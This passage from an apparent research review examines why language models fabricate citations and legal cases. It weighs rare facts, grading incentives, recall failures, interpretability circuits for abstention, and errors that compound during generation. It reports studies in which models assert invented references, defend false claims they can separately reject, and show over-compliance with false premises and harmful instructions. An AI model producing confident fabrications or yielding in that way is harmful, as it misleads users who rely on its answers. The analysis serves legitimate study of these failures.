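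The typical arbitrary fact in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" is closer to small talk than to a reference. "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday" might appear in one post and nowhere else. If half of all such posts described a lunch mentioned nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it wrote about. The details in a biography of an obscure person are probably repeated more often than lunches but less often than references.

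A second problem is the assumption that each question has one right answer. This is true of birthdays, but "cite a case on negligence" has many right answers. The general bound allows for multiple right answers. The ratio |V|/|E| stays small because plausible false citations far outnumber real ones, but the misclassification rate may also be low. Writers cite well-known cases far more often than obscure ones, so a model that recognises only the well-known ones will still judge most real citations correctly.

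Suppose lawyers writing about some point of law cite one of 20 well-known cases 90% of the time and obscure cases the other 10%. A base model has learned the 20 but can't distinguish the obscure cases from invented ones. If it is calibrated, it matches the lawyers' proportions, so about 10% of its citations will be outside the 20, and nearly all of those will be invented. A model that cited only the 20 would invent nothing, but it would be miscalibrated by 10 percentage points.

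The gap in the model's knowledge therefore forces it to invent a case only if the model must also match the variety of human citations. Kalai and colleagues mention other theoretical work describing a similar trade-off, in which models that generalise beyond their training data either produce invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

Post-training removes the need to match that variety. An assistant that hasn't learned Kalai's birthday has to guess or abstain, but one asked for a case on negligence can cite a famous one. Under the grading calculation given earlier, a case that is certainly real never scores less than a doubtful one, however careless the grader. This makes the fabricated cases that remain after post-training harder to explain on either account. They are easiest to explain when the user wants more cases than the model has learned, or when the point is so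 narrow that no well-known case fits it.

### How often a paper is cited

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked at whether frequency matters for references. He asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched nothing.

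The model had to return its answer as structured data with no explanation, a format that Niimi says effectively ruled out "I don't know". It could leave uncertain fields blank, but giving fewer than five papers would have violated the instructions.

Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a reference appears in the training data. He split the 100 references at the median of 818 citations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the more-cited group had a mean accuracy of 1.245, compared with 0.725 for the rest. But nonexistent papers have no citations, and if all 17 invented references were therefore placed in the lower group, the real papers in that group averaged about 1.09. In that case, most of the difference comes from including the invented references in the lower group.

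His analysis of the real papers alone is better evidence. He measured how closely each generated reference resembled the true one, using a similarity score on which 1 is a near-perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75), by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase. (The regression uses 81 papers, although 83 of the references were to real ones.) Titles and first authors became reliable at lower citation counts than other details did. Co-authors and journal names were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than around 1,000 citations.

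Niimi also reports that the model begins to shift from making up details to recalling them at about 90 citations, and that it reproduces references almost word for word from 1,248. The evidence for the upper threshold is weak. Niimi took it from where the scores seemed to level off, and all four of the errors he analyses in detail involve papers with more than 2,600 citations. One of these papers, which introduced retrieval-augmented generation (a method for giving models search results), had 12,218 citations, and GPT-4.1 got its year, venue and one of its authors wrong.

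A paper with 12,218 citations can't be a singleton, and one with 90 almost certainly isn't either, so Kalai and Vempala's doubts about applying their theorem to references look justified. Niimi's data support a looser version of the rare-facts account, in which a reference may need to appear in the training data dozens or hundreds of times before a model can reproduce it. The theorem doesn't predict this, since the ideal learner in its proof needs only one exposure to each fact. Limited capacity might explain the need for repetition, and so might interference between similar references. Niimi suggests interference for one paper that the model seems to have mixed up with others on the same subject.

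Publication years had almost no relationship with citation counts (r = 0.04). Niimi thinks the model estimates a plausible period from the topic. A simpler explanation is that some of the wrong years may come from his prompt and have little to do with what the model has memorized. The prompt asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. In all four errors he analyses in detail, the model gave the year as 2023, although the papers date from 2020 to 2022.

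The study is less informative about wholly invented references, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citation count. In an example Niimi gives from an earlier request about marketing, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Two of its authors' surnames match those on a real marketing paper, the first words of its title match another, and its journal name resembles a real one. A model can evidently have learned many pieces of real references and still combine them into a false one.

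GPT-4.1 had also been through post-training, so Niimi's results can't show what the base model would have done. He cites later work, with a larger sample of 1,000, in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also fabricated references, but those models are post-trained too.

### Does this support the incentive account?

Kalai and Vempala first proposed the singleton argument and also co-wrote the incentive account, so it is unclear whether evidence for one counts for or against the other.

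In one reading, the pretraining and incentive explanations are parts of a single theory, in which pretraining creates errors and evaluation incentives preserve them. Kalai's MIT lecture presented them this way, according to Horokh and Rizzo. Kalai and colleagues write in OpenAI's summary that later training should ideally remove these errors but doesn't fully succeed. They note elsewhere that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. If post-training could make a model behave more like that program, the remaining errors persist because developers reward something else. The incentive account then predicts frequent fabrication in base models.

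The pretraining argument can also be read as making incentives less important. If developers abolished binary grading, base models would still invent references, and so would assistants unless some other part of post-training stopped them. Post-training might fail to remove invented references without rewarding guesses, either because it covers few obscure works or because it gives the model no reliable way to tell which works it can recall accurately.

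The second reading seems fairer when the question is what causes a particular invented reference. Attributing an error to incentives requires evidence that the reward helped keep it there or made it more common, not just that post-training didn't remove it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that current post-training may make some hallucinations worse. If an assistant invented more references than its base model when both wrote reference lists of the same length on the same topics, rare facts could not explain the increase, because post-training doesn't make facts in the pretraining corpus any rarer.

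## Failures of recall and of recognising what is not known

Rarity doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 got the year and venue wrong for a paper with 12,218 citations. Perhaps the model's weights stored the correct details but Niimi's prompt didn't elicit them, or perhaps the weights lacked those details and nothing stopped the model from generating plausible substitutes.

An error such as an invented title could come from three faults. The first is that the fact is absent from the model, meaning no prompt can elicit it. The second is that the fact is stored but out of reach, meaning some prompts elicit it but the user's prompt doesn't. In both cases the model could still decline to answer. The third is that the model answers falsely even though its internal state contains a signal that it lacks the answer. These faults can occur together, for example when the model can't retrieve the real title and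 also doesn't act on a signal that it can't.

### Facts that are stored but out of reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They tested 13 Google and OpenAI models, without search, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question about the missing detail. The fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. It counted as known only if the model met the same threshold on four questions asked without the article.

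Two of the four questions reversed the order in which the article gave the information. If the article says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" is a direct question and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is a reverse one. Models often do worse on reverse questions, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95–98% of the facts, but without writing out reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of the facts that GPT-5.2 could not supply.

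Obscurity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Niimi's finding that models reproduce highly cited papers more accurately could therefore partly reflect differences in recall as well as in what the models store.

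The reversal curse also looks like a recall problem in these data. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. But when Calderon and colleagues offered several possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise the right answer but had trouble producing it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

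The definitions behind the figure of a quarter to a third make failed recall easy to find. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passed each of the four 92% of the time would pass all four only 72% of the time if the results were independent. They aren't, so the real effect is smaller, but the figure still doesn't measure the share of ordinary questions that a model would get wrong. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia is a favourable source. Facts that a model hasn't stored are probably more common among minor journal articles and trial-court decisions.

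If the reversal curse extends to references, it could make citations unusually hard to recall. An article's title comes before its findings on its first page and in most databases. A user who wants support for a claim supplies the finding and needs the title, so the model has to recall them in the opposite order. The prediction is weaker for court cases, because lawyers often state a rule first and then name the case.

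Researchers could adapt the same method to test this. They could give a model a page of a real article up to the point where it cites another work, and see whether the model completes the reference. They could then ask the model, in a new session, for a reference on the same subject. A model that completes the real reference in context but invents one on request has a recall problem, and more training data on that work may not fix it.

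The effects of reasoning before answering support this account. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but no more than a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. It also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

This seems to conflict with the higher hallucination rates that Chen and colleagues found in reasoning models, but the two studies made different comparisons. Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same model and asked for one fact at a time, whereas Chen and colleagues compared differently trained models on long answers. A two-page biography might contain 50 facts, and a model that reasons about the biography as a whole may not retrieve each one separately.

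Failed recall also does not explain why a model invents an answer, because it could still decline. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, fewer than 5% of responses were incomplete, unattempted or impossible to check, so the models almost always gave a definite answer. The prompts asked for short responses containing only the answer, which probably discouraged other kinds of response.

### How a familiar name can turn off "I don't know"

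Interpretability researchers look for an explanation in the model's computation. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for patterns, often called features, that appear when the text has some property, such as being about sport. They can then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

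Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for patterns that track whether a model recognises a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. One pattern appeared almost only on known names, such as LeBron James. Another appeared on unknown names, including the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

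These patterns affect whether the model answers. The researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to a chat version of the model with 2 billion weights. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the model declined almost every question. When they removed the pattern, it declined far fewer than before. Strengthening the "known" pattern made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

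The patterns also influence recall. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and some of them fetch facts about a name. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attended less to unknown names, and that strengthening the "unknown" pattern made them attend less to known names as well. So the pattern that leads a model to decline can also stop it from retrieving a fact it holds.

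Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it works roughly as follows:

1. A question from a user activates "can't answer" features by default. They push the model towards saying that it lacks the information.
2. If the question contains a name the model recognises, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active.
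3. The "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. With the default refusal out of the way, other features determine the answer, in this case basketball.

When the researchers asked Claude about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the "known entity" features did not suppress the refusal and Claude declined to answer. When they activated those features artificially, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess.

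The mechanism can fail because it responds to the name rather than to whether the model has the answer. Anthropic reports that the "known entity" features can become active when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The features then suppress the refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer.

This could produce a citation with a real author and an invented title. Suppose newspapers often quote Hanna Verrick, the invented hydrologist, whenever a river floods. A model trained on those newspapers would recognise her name. If a user asks for an article by her, recognising it suppresses "can't answer", and the model starts to write a title. If it can't recall the title of her only article, the most probable words come from what it has learned about her subject and about titles in general, which could produce "Flood Memory in Gravel Beds".

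Claude 3.5 Haiku has made a similar mistake without any tampering. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep learning researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The "known entity" features were active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly than on Jordan's, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

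In this example the title is real and only its attribution is wrong. Deep learning has a few papers so famous that one of them may be the most likely guess. In a field without such papers, the most likely guess might be a title that doesn't exist. This last point is an inference, but it would be easy to check by asking about well-known people in fields with few famous papers.

The circuit is also only part of the mechanism. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of a model's total computation. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to change features by large amounts to alter the output.

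Fabricated cases in legal briefs are harder to explain this way, because the user may not mention a name. A lawyer who asks for cases on airline liability gives the model no name that it could flag as unfamiliar, and the model writes the case names itself. The patterns that Ferrando and colleagues studied appear on a name's last token. If the same patterns occur for names in the model's own output, they appear only after the model has written the invented name, when they could still lead it to withdraw the case but not prevent it from writing the name.

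A model's internal states may also give no warning that an answer is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations driven by a strong but misleading association from those with no basis in what the model has learned. It finds that association-driven errors look much like correct recall inside the model, because internal states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on learned associations, and much less whether the result is true. The Karpathy answer may be an error of this kind, since both he and the paper in that example have strong links to deep learning.

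### When the signal is there and the model answers anyway

Other errors do come with a usable signal. Ferrando and colleagues found a pattern in a small Gemma chat model that appeared just before the answer and partly predicted whether it would be wrong. Its AUROC was 0.73, meaning that it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so the model gave these wrong answers despite the signal.

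In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens in ten assistant models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. One set included questions to which nobody has a definite answer, such as those about future events. Another paired questions with passages that sometimes lacked the answer. Questions in the third set required several documents to answer, and the researchers had removed one of those documents for some questions.

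Nguyen and colleagues measured whether each model leaned towards answering or abstaining before it wrote anything, using the scores that determine its next-token probabilities. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Insufficient". A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering.

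The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, so the models had a fair amount of information about which questions they couldn't answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

To find where the margin comes from, the researchers attached an adjustable control to each attention head and to the other main component in each layer. They trained the controls to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to turn every control up in one run and down in another. The components whose controls resisted this pressure make up what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

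Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Even for questions that the models declined, the margin moved towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, then turned sharply towards abstention. When the models answered unanswerable questions, this late correction was too weak to prevent an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also amplified each group of components. When they multiplied the output of the answer-promoting components by ten, the models almost stopped declining answerable questions. But the models still answered a substantial share of unanswerable questions when the output of the abstention-promoting components was multiplied by as much as 1,000.

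The answer-promoting components do more than promote answering. Removing them caused far more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry much of the information that distinguishes the two kinds of question, so the models are worse at distinguishing them when the components are removed.

The models contain better information about when to answer than they use. A small neural network that read the circuit's activity correctly decided whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. Using it would also cut the share of answerable questions declined from 32% to 13%.

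For invented legal cases, the main limitation is that the margin describes a decision made before the first token. It matched what the models then did in 97.6% of responses, so it is a good measure of whether a model will answer at all. But a brief may begin with the name of the court, and the model decides whether to include a doubtful tenth case thousands of tokens later. A request for a brief is also answerable, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude false answers to answerable questions from their study.

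### Is this a rival to the incentive account?

Failed recall is a cause of error separate from incentives to guess, because better recall would reduce mistakes even if the grading stayed the same. Errors in which the model has a signal that it doesn't know the answer but fails to act on it are harder to classify. If incentives explain the errors, we should expect the model to guess even when that signal is clear.

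However, the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested were far from guessing every time. They leaned towards declining 32% of the questions they should have answered, about as often as they leaned towards answering those they should have declined. If binary grading had fully shaped their behaviour, they would hardly ever decline. They look more like models trained to abstain but often unable to identify when they should.

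Changing the reward could make a model more cautious, but when the signal is poor, a more cautious model also declines many questions it could answer. Suppose the margins for answerable and unanswerable questions follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.811. To answer only 5% of the unanswerable questions, a model would have to decline about 65% of the answerable ones. A company might reasonably decide that users would not want such an assistant.

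The incentive account could also explain why a model has a poor signal of what it knows. Under binary grading, a model gains nothing by distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't, since it should guess in either case. Penalties for errors would make the distinction valuable, and training might then improve the signal as well as make the model more cautious. The small network trained by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that the signal has room for improvement.

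But it could also be left over from pretraining. Linking an unfamiliar name to the words "I don't know" does little to help a base model imitate obituaries. Ferrando and colleagues found their patterns with tools trained on the base model, and the patterns still controlled refusals in the chat version. They suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism. If so, post-training connected the signal to the output, and the connection may be weak because it was added late.

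*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also points to pretraining. It identifies a set of neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, whose activity helps predict whether a model's answer is a hallucination. In Gemma 3 27B, predictions from these neurons were correct for 84% of general-knowledge answers, compared with 65% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The method was less reliable in some other tests, and in Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than random neurons on questions about things that don't exist.

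Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user who wrongly challenged them, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy requests at the expense of truth or safety. They report that the same neurons already predict hallucinations in the base models, which have not been trained on human ratings. This complicates the broad version of the incentive account, which over-compliance would otherwise suit because it sounds like something that human ratings would teach.

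This is evidence that post-training doesn't create the tendency from nothing, but post-training could still strengthen it. A neuron whose activity predicts errors in a base model could gain much more influence over the output during post-training.

The best way to decide would be to compare one model before and after post-training. Researchers would separately measure how accurately the internal signal distinguishes what the model can answer from what it can't, and how much the signal affects the output. They could measure the effect by strengthening the signal by a fixed amount and recording how much more often the model declines to answer. Both versions would need the same prompt, with a few examples that end in "I don't know", because a base model may not decline without them.

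| Change after post-training | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The signal is as accurate as before but affects the output less | Post-training taught the model to answer despite the signal, as the incentive account predicts. |
| The signal is as accurate as before and affects the output more, though not enough | The weakness dates from pretraining, and post-training only partly corrected it. |
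| The signal is less accurate than before | Post-training made it harder for the model to tell what it knows. |

The result in the top row would most clearly support the incentive account, although post-training involves more than rewards. To isolate the effect of rewards, developers would have to train two copies of the same base model that differ only in how graders treat errors and abstentions. The result in the middle row would weaken the claim that incentives cause the fault, but incentives might still explain why developers did not fully correct it.

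For fabricated citations, researchers should also measure beyond the first token. After the ninth case in a brief, they could compare the score of the token that starts a tenth case with the score of the token that ends the list, both when the model has learned more real cases on the point and when it hasn't. If the base model tends to end the list when it runs out of cases but the assistant carries on, post-training has made the model worse at leaving out what it doesn't know. If both carry on equally often, the cause more likely lies in pretraining or in the list itself.

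## Errors that follow from the text already written

Everything a model has written becomes input for its next token, so a false date in the first paragraph of a biography can lead to a false job in the second. Similarly, a list that has reached item 6 makes item 7 likely. If a model runs out of real cases after nine and invents a tenth, the nine already written may be part of the reason. On this account, many falsehoods in long answers come from the process of generation, even if training never rewarded guessing.

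### Exposure bias

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from real text, even if it predicted the previous token incorrectly. When it writes an answer, it continues from its own tokens. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues described its effect on an older kind of network in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). An early mistake becomes part of the input and can put the network in a state it never encountered in training, where further mistakes are more likely.

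Suppose a model gets one token wrong and writes that Hanna Verrick, the invented hydrologist, finished her doctorate in 2009, two years too early. If the model has learned that she took up her first post in 2011, the biography now has a two-year gap, and a likely way to fill it is with a research fellowship abroad that she never held.

To prepare networks to continue from their own output, Bengio and colleagues replaced some of the real words in training with the network's own predictions, increasing the share as training went on. Image captions improved from 28.8 to 30.6 on a measure of overlap with human captions. Replacing real words with random ones also raised the score, but only to 29.2, so part of the gain probably came from training on noisy text of any kind.

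### How fast errors would compound

If each token has an independent probability e of being wrong, the probability that a text of n tokens contains no errors is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being an error, a text of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being free of errors. For 1,000 tokens, or about two pages, the chance is 0.004%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who used it to claim that models that write token by token are bound to fail on long outputs. They point out that models do write coherent texts of many pages.

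One reason is that tokens differ. Most follow almost automatically from grammar and the preceding words, and Arbuzov and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 9% depend much on distant context. They therefore give the k important tokens a higher error rate than the rest:

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 90 of the 1,000 tokens each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others are always right, the text has a 40% chance of containing no errors. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k, the number of error-prone tokens, grows slowly or stops growing as a text gets longer. They base this on a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data. It may be true of an argument about a single case, but it seems wrong for a reference list, where every new entry needs a new title.

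Errors also aren't independent. The earlier example was a biography with 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true. If the claims were independent, there was a 36% chance that all were true. Suppose instead that they come in four groups of five, and each group is either entirely true (95%) or entirely false (5%). The chance of a biography without errors rises to 81%, although the average number of false claims is still one. If errors lead to other errors, the same average error rate means more biographies with no errors and some with many.

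Finally, models can correct themselves, whereas the formula treats the first error as permanent. A model can write a wrong date and then withdraw it, or take a wrong step in a calculation and still reach the right answer.

### Is exposure bias large?

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that exposure bias was small. The researchers had a model trained on Wikipedia continue an article from either the real text or text the model had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations should have been much better after real text. Human raters scored them only about 1% better for quality and 3% better for consistency with the earlier text. Neither gap clearly grew as the earlier text lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. When the researchers scrambled the words of the real text, the model's writing was worse at first but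 recovered as it went on.

The raters judged whether the writing was grammatical, informative and logical, and nobody asked them to check facts. A model can recover its fluency and still make false claims. In a sample from the study, the model continues its own text about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, by writing that he flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. They had a small GPT-2 model write up to 512 tokens and measured how far its predictions differed from those of a better-trained version. Doubling the length of a text should double the total error if errors don't accumulate, and quadruple it in the worst case. They report that total error grew nearly quadratically with length.

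The extra error was modest, however. In the worst case, a 512-token text could have 512 times as much error as it would without accumulation. Arora and colleagues measured about 1.4 times as much when software picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, and 1.6 times when it always picked the most probable one. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Neither study counted false statements, and both used models that are tiny by current standards.

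### Snowballing

Snowballing is the more specific claim that a model produces further falsehoods to stay consistent with one it has already written. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this by checking whether models would reject their own false claims when asked about them separately.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" reports a test of 1,500 yes-or-no questions in three equal sets. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 60% of the questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. GPT-4 said in one case that 9677 was not prime because it was 13 × 745. In a new session, it said that 13 was not a factor of 9677.

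On average across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. ChatGPT's figure ranged from 37% for factors to 97% for flights. So for many of these errors, the model could identify the false claim when it was presented separately, even though it had written that claim to support its answer.

Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably test whether a large number is prime in the computation that produces one token. It therefore has to give an answer before it can work one out, and an explanation is then expected to follow. After "9677 is not a prime number because", the likely continuation is a pair of factors.

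A model that tended to say "no" would have done well on the recognition test even without recognizing the claims as false, because the correct response to a false claim was always to reject it. Zhang and colleagues don't report asking the models about true claims for comparison.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced GPT-4's error rate from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. The share of all questions on which GPT-4 made a snowballed error fell from 72% to less than 4%. The paper stresses that snowballing persisted in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, but there were only 58 of these.

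A request for legal authority can have the same effect as one of these questions. If a model begins "Yes, several courts have held this", its next sentence should name a court. A user who asks for "supporting cases" has already assumed that such cases exist. But invented cases may be harder for a model to recognise than invented factors, since a chatbot can also say that a case it invented is real.

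### Planted errors and newer models

Rerunning these question sets on current reasoning models would be inexpensive and useful, but no one seems to have published such a test. In the closest experiments, researchers insert errors into a model's context and measure what the model does next. Most of these experiments use calculations or science questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about citations.

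In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge, and most models almost never failed the first step. Even so, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

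The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so a wrong starting total did not lower its score. More planted errors still led to more new ones. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse after one with errors.

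Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and report that it also affects agents on multi-step tasks. They suggest it has the same source as a model's useful ability to learn from examples in its prompt, except that here the examples are the model's own wrong answers.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have worked out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced the effect in models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. A model writing a biography can't ignore its earlier text, because later paragraphs have to fit the earlier ones.

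Each step also has to be hard enough for the model to get it wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models that only had to add 1 at each turn kept an accurate count.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into a model's earlier turns and compared its accuracy on each problem with and without them. For GPT-4.1, accuracy without the errors was a poor predictor of accuracy with them (a rank correlation of 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73. These figures suggest that a model can be confident of an answer and still get it wrong after earlier mistakes, and that models differ greatly in this respect, though they don't show how much accuracy fell.

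Models also do worse when the error comes from someone else. *PHRBench* (2026) added either a true or a false statement to questions on chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with the false statement, and models rarely corrected it and then reached the right answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Its answers averaged about 45 tokens, so it wrote out little reasoning that could have exposed the error. This is weaker evidence about errors in a model's own text, because a model may reasonably trust a statement in the user's question.

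The first mistake can also occur in a model's reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that when reasoning models answered wrongly, they sometimes repeated the same flawed step or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. It found neither problem in comparable models without reasoning training, although those models usually write much less reasoning, so a flaw has fewer chances to recur. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models reflecting on their work tend to favour agreement with the prompt over factual correctness. Rereading a false premise in this way may only make a model more likely to stick to it.

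### The pull of form

Even if everything written so far is true, it can make a false continuation likely. After "See Smith v.", nearly every plausible continuation is a name, whether or not that case exists.

Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 99.5% to names at this point, with no more than 2% on any one name, and 0.1% to words that would break off the citation. Some name is then almost certain to come next, though which one is very uncertain. Software that samples according to these probabilities will nearly always pick a name, and software that picks the most probable token always will. To avoid inventing a case, the model would have to avoid starting the citation, which requires advance indication that it can't finish it correctly.

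Lists have the same effect on a larger scale. If a user asks for ten cases and the model has learned only six, it could stop after the sixth. But the request and the model's own opening line, "Here are ten cases", both make it likely to write "7." and then another case. Kalai and Vempala noted that retractions are rare in training data, and so are lists whose writers give up partway through.

The text already written helps explain why fabrications are so specific. In ordinary prose, a model could write that a court decided something "around 2010", but a legal citation requires a volume, page, court and exact year. Once the model has started a citation, it has to fill in these details, and they are likely to be wrong if the facts are rare or the model fails to recall them.

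There is little direct evidence on how strong this pull is. Related evidence comes from Zhang's models, which tended to commit to an answer in the first token, and from Niimi's prompt, which required exactly five papers in a fixed format. Audits that compare answers with and without a request for citations can also give some indication of its strength.

Incentives complicate this explanation because they can encourage the same errors. A grader can see at once that a list has seven items instead of ten, but needs a database to discover that three items in a full list don't exist. Post-training could therefore strengthen a model's tendency to complete the format it has started, even with invented items.

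Researchers could test this more cleanly by giving a base model the heading "Three cases on this point" or "Ten cases on this point", followed by the same three real cases, and measuring how often it adds a fourth and whether that case exists. If the "Ten cases" heading produces more invented cases, the form of the existing text can cause fabrication without any reward for guessing. Running the same test on the assistant version would show how much post-training adds.

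### Where falsehoods fall in a long answer

If errors build up during writing, they should be more common towards the end of an answer. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested this on summaries of long documents. They split each summary into five equal parts, broke its sentences into small claims, and used a model to score how well the document supported each claim, from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for summaries of Wikipedia text written by two of the four models tested.

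| Model and document length | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 3,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Summaries by Llama, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini became less faithful towards the end, but Mistral's showed no steady decline. In a comparison on news articles, the faithfulness of human-written summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, so not all summaries get less faithful towards the end.

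Yang and colleagues link the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the last sentence of its summary as to the first or middle sentence, while Mistral treated all three about equally. They infer that a model hallucinates more as it relies more on its own text and less on the document. Their evidence is a correlation from a comparison of two models.

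Better evidence comes from an attempt to fix the problem. When Llama summarised the document in chunks and then merged the results, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75, and almost all of the decline disappeared.

Rare facts are a poor explanation for this pattern, because the document supplies every fact the model needs. Incentives could explain it if raters check the end of a summary less carefully than the beginning. But raters might also skim the end of the merged summary, so the result fits a problem with long generation better than learned carelessness.

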